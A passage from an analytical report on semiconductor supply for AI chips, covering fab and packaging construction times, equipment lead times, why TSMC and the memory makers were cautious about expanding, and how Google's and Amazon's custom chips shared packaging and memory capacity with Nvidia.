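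Yongin is taking longer, probably in part because it is a new industrial cluster, whereas M15X stands beside an existing fab. The first Yongin fab will have six cleanrooms. Tech Times reports that SK Hynix plans to start each one six months after the previous one and reach full capacity in the first half of 2030, about two and a half years after the first production. Samsung was due to break ground on its Yongin fab in late October 2026 and start operating it in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). That implies 26 to 38 months from groundbreaking to operation.

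### What buying a building saved

In mid-August 2024, TSMC agreed to buy a factory in Tainan from Innolux, a maker of display panels. The price was NT$17.14 billion (about $531 million), according to SemiWiki's *TSMC to acquire Innolux Tainan plant for NT 17bn*. By comparison, Blaschitz estimates that the building alone for a new leading-edge wafer fab costs $4 billion to $6 billion.

TSMC bought an existing building for its AP8 packaging plant mainly to avoid a slow environmental assessment, according to supply-chain sources in TrendForce's *TSMC's Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024). The building needed only internal changes. TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) reported that TSMC inaugurated the plant on 2 April 2025. Suppliers had expected to start delivering tools that month.

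The Innolux building was due to receive tools about 8 months after the purchase, compared with 18 months after groundbreaking at Chiayi, a saving of 10 months. Mishaps at Chiayi caused some of that gap. If tools had arrived there in August 2025, as TSMC once planned, the saving would have been 7 months. Neither figure includes the time TSMC saved by skipping the environmental assessment.

It is harder to measure how much sooner a purchased factory reaches production. Sources expected small-scale output from the Innolux factory by the end of 2025, 16 months after the purchase, but the 25 months for Chiayi are counted to mass production. TSMC's Jun He said that building a CoWoS plant used to take three to five years and now takes one and a half to two, according to TrendForce. If a new plant takes one and a half to two years, a purchased one that produced its first packages after 16 months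 would be only two to eight months faster.

Tool deliveries may have limited the conversion more than building work did. In July 2025, Grand Process Technology, a Taiwanese maker of packaging tools, said it usually delivers in six to nine months, according to the Taipei Times. If TSMC ordered tools when it bought the factory, the building and the tools would have been ready at about the same time. Suitable buildings are also scarce, and TSMC had to outbid Micron for this factory.

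### Why packaging plants are easier to build

The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than on a computing die, with features hundreds of nanometres wide or more instead of tens. So packaging lines don't need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. According to Potoroaca's *Equipment delays are slowing chipmakers' expansion plans*, an EUV machine has over 100,000 components from almost 800 suppliers and costs up to $200 million. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to a list VerWey cites. M15X needs EUV too, so a new memory fab depends on the same scarce machines as a logic fab.

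Packaging lines use lithography, polishing, etching and deposition, and some of their tools come from the companies that supply wafer fabs, including ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. But they need far less money than wafer fabs. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Of that, 70 to 80 percent ($42 billion to $51 billion) is for advanced wafer processes, and 10 to 20 percent ($6 billion to $13 billion) is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

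Packaging's coarser features also make the building's requirements less strict. A wafer fab is extremely sensitive to vibration, and VerWey notes that a modern one uses around five million gallons of water a day and can consume as much electricity as 50,000 homes. A display factory already has large cleanrooms and industrial utilities, which are enough for packaging after some changes but would be a poor starting point for a 3 nm line. Starting production is also simpler. TrendForce's sources expected trial production at the Innolux plant to take about one extra quarter.

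### Faster building in 2025 and 2026

TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware. A phase is a section of a fab that can start production separately. Some of the nine are conversions, such as 5 nm lines that now make 3 nm wafers, so the number of new production lines has grown less than the total.

TSMC's Cliff Hou said the company was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere at the same time, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). The 13 in Taiwan include packaging plants. TSMC used to build four or five fabs at once.

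Individual projects have sped up much less. In February 2026, SK Hynix moved the opening of Yongin's first cleanroom from May 2027 to February 2027, which shortened the wait after its July 2024 decision from 34 months to 31, or by 9 percent. Wang reports in *SK Hynix reportedly advances M15X ramp, opens second cleanroom ahead of schedule* that the company also began moving tools into M15X's second cleanroom about two months early. The largest gain among these projects is six months, at Kaohsiung.

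Companies have gained more by building several fabs at once. In June, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company had brought forward the schedule for the whole Yongin cluster by 12 years. It had planned to build four fabs one after another, and overlapping them is the most likely way to save so much time. This adds capacity around 2030 but little in 2027. TSMC estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, so one it started in mid-2026 would be ready between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and production would still have to ramp up after that.

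TSMC has also found ways to save time after construction. It told its 2026 technology symposium that it could transfer the 2 nm process between sites 20 percent faster than the 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware, but it didn't give the time in months. In Arizona, TSMC reportedly gave up on finding a separate site for a packaging plant because that would take too long. It plans instead to use land on its existing campus reserved for a sixth wafer fab, and could start installing tools there by the end of 2027.

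### Longer waits for tools

Tool deliveries have slowed as more fabs have been built. According to 陳's *6個月變1年！半導體擴產遇瓶頸*, the eight-month wait that some reports give for chipmaking tools applies to Korean suppliers, while the five largest toolmakers take about a year. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, gives a shorter time for packaging tools, but TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) gives a much longer one for the most advanced packaging tools.

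| Tools | Earlier wait (months) | Wait in mid-2026 (months) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging tools in general | 4 | at least 6 | CNews |
| Tools from some Korean suppliers | 3–4 | 6–8 | 陳 |
| Main tools of the five largest makers | about 6 | about 12 | 陳 |
| High-end packaging and test tools | – | over 18 | TrendForce |

Much of this information comes from one Korean newspaper, ETNews, so the agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it looks. The Korea Times gives 18 months to two years as the typical wait for semiconductor equipment, which may reflect the long order times for lithography machines. Potoroaca reported warnings of similar waits, up to 18 months, in 2022, when toolmakers were short of parts such as lenses, valves and microcontrollers.

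The supply of lithography machines is unlikely to catch up with demand soon. ASML plans to increase its capacity for making EUV and older immersion machines by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that this would not meet demand. The industry association SEMI expects 13 new 300 mm fabs or production lines to start up in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to Link Magazine, a Dutch trade publication. The fabs differ in size and many don't need EUV, but the expected 77 percent rise in openings shows why toolmakers are struggling to keep up.

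TSMC said in July that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it plans capacity with toolmakers well in advance. This can be true even during a general shortage if TSMC reserved its machines early and other companies have to wait. A single late machine can still cause a long delay. According to Tech Times, suppliers told the Korean trade publication The Elec that one missing type of tool could stall an entire cleanroom phase at Yongin, where the schedule has no slack between phases.

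Longer waits for tools delay converted buildings more than new ones, which take longer to get ready. Installation can't start until both the building and the tools are ready. At Chiayi, the building took 18 months, so a 12-month wait for tools would have caused no delay if TSMC had ordered them at groundbreaking. The Innolux factory was ready after about 8 months. If its tools had taken 18 months to arrive, and installation and testing another 8, production would have started after 26 months, about as long as at Chiayi.

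The same applies to empty space in an existing plant. In 2023, new lines there could deliver their first chips five to eight months after the tools were ordered, plus installation time. With an 18-month wait for tools and two months for packaging and testing, the first chips would take at least 20 months, even if the building were ready on the first day.

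## Why did suppliers not expand faster?

Suppliers' caution limited expansion in 2023 and 2024, while physical limits mattered more by 2026. TSMC's capital spending on buildings and equipment fell in both 2023 and 2024. SK Hynix lost money in 2023, and Samsung was still telling investors in 2025 that it would avoid building too much. By 2026, TSMC and SK Hynix were trying to expand faster than construction and equipment deliveries allowed.

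### Why a supplier might wait

SK Hynix's M15X memory fab costs more than 20 trillion won, about $14 billion at the exchange rate of early 2026. If customers disappear, the owner can't recover most of that money, because a fab has few other uses. Idle production lines also reduce profits. In the second quarter of 2023, TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell to 54.1 percent, which the company blamed on lower use of its production lines and higher electricity costs. Three years later, with demand far above supply, its gross margin was 67.7 percent.

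Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant costs $10 billion, earns $3 billion a year after running costs, and becomes obsolete in five years. If demand holds, the plant earns $15 billion, for a profit of $5 billion. If demand slumps after the first year and earnings fall to $0.5 billion a year, the plant earns only $5 billion and the supplier loses $5 billion. If the supplier instead waits a year to see whether demand lasts, it gives up the first year's $3 billion but avoids building just before a slump.

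| Choice | Profit if demand holds ($ billion) | Profit if demand slumps ($ billion) | Average profit at a 40% chance of a slump ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5 | −5 | 1.0 |
| Wait a year | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Build now, with customers guaranteeing $2 billion a year | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |

At a 40 percent chance of a slump, building now makes money on average, but waiting makes slightly more. Building now is better only if the chance is below 37.5 percent. With the guarantee, building now is better however likely the slump is.

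Suppliers also earned much less profit than Nvidia from each extra Hopper chip, because the parts cost only a small fraction of the chip's price. But TSMC or a memory maker would have borne the cost of an empty plant. It could therefore have made sense for TSMC to build less than Nvidia wanted, even if both companies forecast the same demand.

Orders can also exaggerate demand. A customer that expects to receive only part of its order may order more than it needs, and two chip designers may reserve capacity for the same data centre. Suppose a cloud company will buy 100,000 chips, and Nvidia and AMD each expect to win 70 percent of the business. TSMC then receives requests for 140,000 chips. Wei said of this problem in July 2026 that he believed every customer but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC says it checks the sites, buildings and server racks of AI data centres to make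 sure its chips won't end up in storage.

### What suppliers spent and expected

The table compares TSMC's capital spending with its revenue. The spending figures come from TrendForce for 2022 and 2023, and from the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) for 2024 and 2025. Revenue for 2022 and 2023 is calculated from TSMC's reported operating income and margins. Revenue for 2026 assumes the 44 percent growth forecast in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

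| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36.3 | 76 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | 60–64 | about 176 | 34–36% |

In 2024, TSMC's revenue grew by about 30 percent, but its capital spending fell slightly. Capital spending then grew at roughly the same rate as revenue. Each dollar probably added less capacity than before because, according to TSMC, 2 nm capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of 3 nm capacity.

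TSMC repeatedly spent less than it had planned. In July 2023, when CoWoS packaging was already short, TSMC said it would tighten its spending because of near-term uncertainty. It spent less that year than even its reduced forecast of about $32 billion, according to AllMind AI's *TSM Q4 2023 Earnings Call*. For 2024, TSMC budgeted $28 billion to $32 billion. In July it raised the lower end to $30 billion, according to AllMind AI's *TSM Q2 2024 Earnings Call*, but it spent just under $30 billion.

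Executives doubted that the surge in AI demand would last. On the July 2023 call, Liu said TSMC could not extrapolate from the "short-term frenzy" or predict whether the sudden demand would continue into the next year. TSMC expected revenue from AI processors for servers, then about 6 percent of its total, to grow by close to 50 percent a year for five years. At that rate, it would have reached about $9 billion in 2025. TSMC later said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. The two categories may not match exactly, but TSMC appears to have underestimated AI demand by more than half.

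TSMC had recently expanded too fast. Its capital spending was higher in 2022 than in 2023 or 2024, and its wafer shipments fell 21 percent in 2023. In July 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was asking customers to be more realistic because he didn't want to repeat the mistakes of 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic and shortages had temporarily raised demand. He also said AI demand was "more real" than demand in those years, according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*.

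When TSMC announced a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion in January 2026, Wei was still "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. He said careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances. He also looked into supplies of electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling equipment, and one cloud company told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

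The figures for the memory makers are less complete. SK Hynix went from an operating loss in 2023 to a record operating profit of 47 trillion won in 2025, according to TechCentral. A Samsung representative told investors in 2025 that the company would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion and "minimize the risk of oversupply", PC Gamer reported. The representative was speaking about memory in general, not HBM alone.

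SK Hynix said in December 2025 that it would invest about 30 percent of its 2026 sales in facilities, but that this was unlikely to end the shortage. Techzine put the company's 2026 commitment to HBM and advanced DRAM at about $15 billion. That sum may not include all of its investment, and it is less than 30 percent of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone. SK Hynix was not short of money to expand by that quarter, when it made an operating profit of about €56 billion, according to Evertiq.

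### The case for physical limits

A supplier that wants to expand can still lack tools, buildings, engineers or a product that customers have approved. At TSMC's first Arizona fab in 2023, too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, but still postponed production to 2025. Extra production lines could not solve Samsung's main problem with HBM3E, which was getting its stacks to pass Nvidia's tests.

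Some steps take years at any budget. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, a future generation after 2 nm, and bring it to high-volume production. Customers also need time to design chips for a new process. But these lead times delay new generations more than they slow the expansion of existing ones, because TSMC can build another 3 nm fab without developing the process again.

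Smaller suppliers can also hold back an expansion. CoWoS packages, for example, need substrates. The chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, said in September 2026 that his industry relied heavily on small and medium-sized Japanese companies for important tools and materials, according to TrendForce. Unless those companies expand too, substrates could become scarce even if TSMC builds more packaging lines.

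Packaging capacity may have grown quickly because expanding it put less money at risk, or because it was easier to build. TSMC set aside about 10 percent of its 2024 budget, or $3 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Even if it had spent all of that on packaging and demand had then collapsed, it would have lost little compared with the cost of an unneeded wafer fab. But packaging lines also use simpler tools and need less demanding buildings than wafer fabs do, so we can't tell from the growth rate alone which reason mattered more.

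### Unwilling or unable?

Three kinds of evidence help to show whether suppliers were unable or unwilling to expand faster. If a supplier wants to expand but can't, its budget should rise with orders, and some of the money may go unspent when tools arrive late. If it is unwilling to expand, its budget should stay flat or fall while customers wait.

Any seller can charge more during a shortage, so rising prices are weaker evidence that a supplier is unwilling to expand than high profits combined with little new investment.

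Prepayment is the most direct evidence of why suppliers did not expand faster, because a customer that pays in advance takes on part of the risk of expanding. A supplier that refuses prepayment probably either can't build faster or prefers to keep supply tight. If it accepts prepayment and output still lags, physical limits are the more likely cause.

TSMC announced a large expansion of its packaging capacity within three months of the customer's call in April 2023. But its first plans were smaller than what it could build. In mid-2023, DigiTimes's sources expected capacity at the end of 2024 to be only about half of what later estimates give. If that figure reflected TSMC's real plan, the plan wasn't kept so low by a shortage of tools or buildings. Investors had doubts too. In July 2023 an analyst asked whether TSMC might have too much packaging capacity after 2024, according to Insider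 Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

TSMC doesn't seem to have kept packaging scarce to raise its price. When an analyst suggested in 2023 that TSMC charge more for CoWoS, Wei replied that customers cared most about assured supply, though he added that TSMC would also "sell our value". In July 2026 he said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing method called EMIB-T. He had a commercial reason to welcome it, because most of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers and customers can buy more of them if another company packages the chips.

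The evidence suggests that caution slowed the expansion of packaging capacity for some months in 2023, and that physical limits slowed it after that. TSMC kept raising its targets, and in August 2024 it agreed to buy a factory rather than wait for a new one. There is no clear evidence on whether it turned down prepayments.

TSMC cut its total spending in 2023 and 2024, and most of that money was for advanced wafer processes. It still had idle 5 nm lines in 2023, so the cuts didn't reduce the supply of AI chips at the time. But a new fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's caution in those years contributed to the shortage of 3 nm wafers in 2026. TSMC also followed its usual policy of not expanding a process generation after reaching its original target.

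TSMC has raised wafer prices, but by much less than the shortage might have allowed. Wei said customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed. Tom's Hardware reports increases of 5 to 10 percent for advanced wafers in 2027. Customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by up to 25 percent.

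TSMC's spending in 2026 looks more like that of a company willing to expand. It raised its budget in July but spent only $40.64 billion in the first nine months, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach the bottom of its $60 billion to $64 billion range, TSMC would need to spend about $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 percent more than in the third. If it falls short, late deliveries of chipmaking tools or slow construction would be more likely causes than caution, although TSMC has said it expects no bottlenecks.

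**Memory.** Samsung's 2025 statement is direct evidence of caution. SK Hynix was already selling HBM more than a year ahead in August 2024, so a lack of orders can't explain why it didn't expand faster. But it may not have been able to build more. Its M15X fab took 18 months from approval to first tools, so part of the delay was construction time.

Profits in 2026 were high enough to pay for much faster expansion. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter, yet it planned to double its wafer capacity over five years, which is only about 15 percent growth a year. The plan covers all memory wafers, and SK Hynix can expand HBM faster by shifting wafers from conventional DRAM. Even so, the low rate could reflect caution as well as the time new fabs take to build. Micron has let customers take on some of the risk by accepting cash deposits from them.

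### How caution weakened

Customers have taken over more of the risk in the memory market. In January 2026 the head of SK Hynix's American business said many AI customers were moving from one-year supply agreements to multi-year contracts. By October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Evertiq reports that prices under these agreements follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. The minimum price works like the guaranteed income in the example above, as long as it is high enough and the customer can still pay in a slump.

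Epoch AI describes reported offers from customers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and lithography machines. Such payments would also make customers share the loss if demand fell. But they wouldn't shorten the queue for lithography machines. They would mainly help SK Hynix compete with other chipmakers for them.

TSMC became more willing to spend during 2026. By July it expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated, though it raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget by only 15 percent. Most of the extra equipment must therefore be for later years, unless the original budget already allowed for a large increase. TSMC also said it would spend far more over the next three years than the $101 billion it had spent in the previous three. In October, the lithography company ASML said customers were already looking to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to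 The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

Both companies have kept some freedom to slow down. SK Hynix says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment flexibly. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona but gave no firm schedule, because the timing depends on the market and customer demand.

Chipmakers have faced pressure from analysts and investors both to expand and to hold back. In July some analysts on TSMC's earnings call urged the company to show more determination to expand. But *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reported that TSMC's higher spending hurt investor sentiment even though its profits beat expectations. Some investors also feared that a South Korean government plan to double the country's memory capacity in five years would increase SK Hynix's and Samsung's losses in a downturn.

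Suppliers have reason to worry, because a few very large companies buy much of their output. Bank of America expected the biggest cloud companies to invest about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, according to TechCentral. The bank judged that they could still raise the money easily. But Meta was reportedly looking to sell excess AI computing capacity. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said chipmakers would quickly be affected if funding costs or a slowdown at AI labs led the biggest buyers to spend more slowly, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

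Even Wei, who expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, said in July that he wasn't sure whether demand would dip before then. A short dip could be expensive for a supplier whose new plants open just as it begins. Because a fab takes years to build, suppliers must accept that risk long before they know when a dip might come.

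## Did custom chips from Google and Amazon add to supply or only divide it?

In 2024 and 2025, custom chips mostly divided a supply that TSMC and the memory makers had already limited. Google and Amazon used the same factories as Nvidia, and Nvidia's share of both packaging and memory grew even as Google's and Amazon's chip programmes expanded. Custom chips may add to supply from 2027, mainly because Google is reportedly turning to Intel for packaging that TSMC can't provide.

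### How Google and Amazon get their chips made

A custom AI chip is one that a cloud company designs for its own data centres. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, which helps turn the design into a chip that TSMC can make, and also arranges the manufacturing. In August 2023, *Broadcom's Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) already ranked Broadcom second to Nvidia in revenue from AI chips. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek joined as a second partner for the eighth generation of TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

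Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that Broadcom will have 60 percent of the market for such design partnerships in 2027 and Marvell 8 percent.

None of these partners runs a leading-edge fab. A second partner gives Google more engineers and a better bargaining position, but no additional wafers.

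Google's and Amazon's chips competed with Nvidia's for only some inputs. Epoch AI notes that TPUs and Trainium chips use CoWoS-S packaging. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, which was reportedly harder to get in mid-2025, so some custom chips probably used packaging capacity that Blackwell couldn't have used. Google's seventh-generation TPU also uses 3 nm wafers, while Blackwell uses 5 nm ones. But both chips use HBM3E, so they competed more directly for memory.

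### Who got the packaging and memory

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates. Google's and AMD's packaging shares for 2024 are their wafers divided by a total of about 350,000. Amazon's figures for 2025 are the four designers' combined share minus the shares of the other three.

| Designer | CoWoS wafers, 2024 | CoWoS wafers, 2025 | Share of CoWoS, 2024 | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM, 2025 |
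|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 187,000 | 377,000 | 53% | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 51,000 | 81,000 | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 49,000 | 55,000 | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | – | about 47,000 | – | 7% | 6% |

DigiTimes's sources said in June 2023 that Nvidia would use about half of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

Google packaged about 60 percent more wafers in 2025 than in 2024, but its share fell because Nvidia's use doubled. AMD's share fell the most, though not necessarily because Nvidia crowded it out. Demand for AMD's MI325X was weaker than expected, and export controls disrupted sales of its MI308X.

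Nvidia's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose much more, from 46 to 69 percent. Google, Amazon and AMD together bought about 20 percent of the world's HBM by value in both years, and their spending on it nearly doubled, from $3.7 billion to $7.2 billion. Nvidia's gain came largely at the expense of all other buyers, whose share fell from 34 to 10 percent, partly because American export controls cut off Chinese customers.

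JP Morgan, which doesn't publish its method, gives custom chips a larger share but slower growth than Epoch AI does. It attributes 70,000 packaging wafers to Broadcom in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, a rise of 37 percent. Its figures for AMD, 45,000 and 52,000 wafers, are close to Epoch AI's. For memory in 2025, TrendForce gives slightly higher shares to Google (9 percent), Amazon (8 percent) and AMD (10 percent).

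Epoch AI estimates that Amazon produced 210,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2025, then 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 in the next three quarters, or nearly 1.1 million over the year. Output grew by about 17 percent a quarter, and Epoch AI projected 390,000 chips for the first quarter of 2026. These estimates rest largely on Amazon's disclosure of its total. Epoch AI doesn't model parts that Google's and Amazon's partners hold in stock, so it probably understates how much memory the two companies used.

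### How suppliers choose between customers

TSMC doesn't publish rules for dividing scarce capacity, so the evidence comes from what customers do and what analysts hear. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" for 3 nm wafers. They say it favours AI customers over phone makers because AI chips are larger and more complex to package, bring in more money, and account for most of its growth. AI companies can also show orders for several years ahead. This explains why TSMC put AI customers ahead of phone makers, but it explains little about how TSMC chose between Nvidia and Google.

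Ordering early seems to help. Nvidia ordered computing wafers in 2023 before it could package them, and held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. It told investors it was "ordering to secure long lead-time components". A company that buys parts early risks being left with them, and Google and Amazon may be less willing to take that risk for a chip with only one or a few users.

Large buyers also have an advantage. Wccftech's *Google TPU may deliver impressive performance* cites the Taiwanese firm Fubon Research as saying that Apple and Nvidia had filled TSMC's existing supply chain, which left little room for Google, a relatively new high-volume customer. The claim that Google was relatively new is only partly convincing, because Broadcom was already the third-largest user of CoWoS in mid-2023.

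The evidence for prepayment is better in memory, where Micron has taken cash deposits, than in packaging. Broadcom worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for its customers OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. An AI company with secured funding can place a firmer order, and Broadcom can then make firmer commitments to its own suppliers.

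By 2026, customers were reserving supply years ahead. Google signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom covering future generations of TPUs, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had secured enough supply, including wafers, substrates and memory, to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and again to $230 billion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. But he said demand for 2027 still exceeded what Broadcom could supply.

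### Google's reported cut for 2026

The clearest reported case of a custom chip programme losing out is Google's. The Korea Economic Daily reported that Google had cut its 2026 production target from around 4 million TPUs to 3 million because it couldn't get enough CoWoS capacity, which Nvidia had secured through priority allocations. Briefly's *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth* relayed the report to English readers.

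Google was still interested in TPUs. SemiAnalysis saw very large increases in TPU orders for 2026, including at least 1 million TPUs for Anthropic, once Google decided to sell systems to outside customers. In *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production* (December 2025), Liu and Chen also expected packaging and memory to limit growth. But neither Google nor TSMC appears to have confirmed the cut, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives a Google projection of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026.

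Shipments fit the lower target better. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second, which implies a second-quarter figure of around 485,000. Epoch AI had earlier projected 441,000 for the first quarter, with a 90 percent interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The three quarters add up to about 1.7 million. If TPU shipments then grew by 30 percent, the rate Broadcom forecast for its AI revenue, the year's total would be about 2.8 million. Reaching 4 million would require shipments to nearly triple in the last quarter. Any chips Google gets through MediaTek would raise the total.

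The computing power of these TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than four-fifths of what Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the rise came from a larger number of chips, but the average chip was also about 20 percent more powerful.

Google could have got this increase without reducing anyone else's output. If 16 TPUs fit on a packaging wafer, as with the B200, the extra 315,000 chips needed about 6,600 wafers a month. If the year-end estimates are right and growth was even, TSMC was adding capacity for about 15,000 more wafers a month every quarter in 2026, so Google needed less than half of one quarter's growth. Nvidia would probably have used those wafers if Google hadn't.

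### Computing power from the same parts

Dividing a fixed supply of wafers and memory differently can change total computing power, because some chips provide more computing power per wafer or gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes Google's seventh-generation TPU as having two computing chiplets and 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, the same amount of memory as a B200. The table assumes that the TPU also takes up as much of the packaging wafer as a B200 and that a B300 has the same 8-bit speed as a B200, and it ignores packaging losses.

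| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents per packaging wafer | H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 29 | 12.5 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 192 | 40 | 13.0 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 288 | 40 | 8.7 |
| TPU v7 | 2.3 | 192 | 37 | 12.0 |

Replacing B200s with TPUs would have lowered total computing power by about 8 percent, whether packaging or memory was the bottleneck. But if the TPU's dies are smaller than the B200's, more TPUs fit on a wafer, and TPUs might provide more computing power than B200s from the same packaging capacity.

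The B300 makes a bigger difference. It accounted for most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025, when memory was probably the bottleneck. A gigabyte of memory in a TPU supported nearly 40 percent more peak computing power than a gigabyte in a B300, so by this measure Google's share of the memory added to the world's computing power. But Nvidia gave the B300 more memory to make it better at running large models, and peak computing power doesn't reflect that benefit. Epoch AI cautions that its H100-equivalents are most accurate for training models, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed.

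In SemiAnalysis's tests of running models, the seventh-generation TPU didn't beat Nvidia's Blackwell chips across most of the range tested. But when each user received 20 tokens (pieces of words) per second, the TPU produced 9,364 tokens per second in total, about 5 percent more than the Nvidia chip's 8,903.

Nvidia's newest chips have much more peak computing power per gigabyte of memory than Google's. Based on specifications from Tom's Hardware, Rubin can perform about 122 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for every 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The figure is 58 quadrillion for Google's eighth-generation training chip, the TPU 8t, and 35 quadrillion for the TPU 8i, which Google designed for running models. AMD's MI455X falls between Nvidia's and Google's chips, at 93 quadrillion.

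Counting the silicon in the memory reduces Rubin's lead over the TPU 8t from 2.1-fold to about 1.6-fold. Rubin uses HBM4, which Chiam and colleagues say could need nearly four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, compared with about three times for earlier HBM. Google stayed with HBM3E. That choice may also make use of memory that Nvidia wouldn't buy for Rubin, because production lines that couldn't yet meet Nvidia's HBM4 requirements could still supply HBM3E for TPUs. In March 2026, memory makers were struggling to produce HBM4 as fast as Nvidia wanted, and Micron was behind its rivals.

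### Did more buyers bring more capacity?

Google's orders probably did little to cause TSMC's packaging expansion in 2025, because Nvidia's demand alone would have justified most of the new lines. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC could package about 294,000 more wafers that year than in 2024. Nvidia took about 190,000 of them, or 65 percent, and Google took 30,000, or 10 percent.

Additional buyers could still have made expansion less risky for TSMC. If Nvidia lost customers to Google, TSMC could package TPUs instead. But this protects TSMC only against a shift in demand from one AI chip to another. The cloud companies behind custom chips are also among Nvidia's largest customers, so a slump in AI spending would reduce orders for both.

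Broadcom is now paying for some capacity itself. It plans to start using a substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027 and to invest $1.4 billion in semiconductor production capacity in one quarter of 2026, according to cash.ch's *Broadcom hebt Prognose für KI-Umsatz deutlich an*. The plant may also help other companies if it leaves them more of the existing substrate supply.

Other packaging companies have also gained from the shortage. TSMC's customers can use ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, or Amkor for similar work. This growth doesn't depend on custom chips, since Nvidia also went to Amkor to package H200s for China.

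Intel has a stronger link to custom chips. Its EMIB method places small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a separate interposer, and the EMIB-T version is especially suited to custom AI chips, according to TecnoAndroid. Google and Amazon are both adopting EMIB to different degrees. Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel's EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 capacity would add about 15 to 17 percent to the 260,000 wafers per month expected from TSMC that year.

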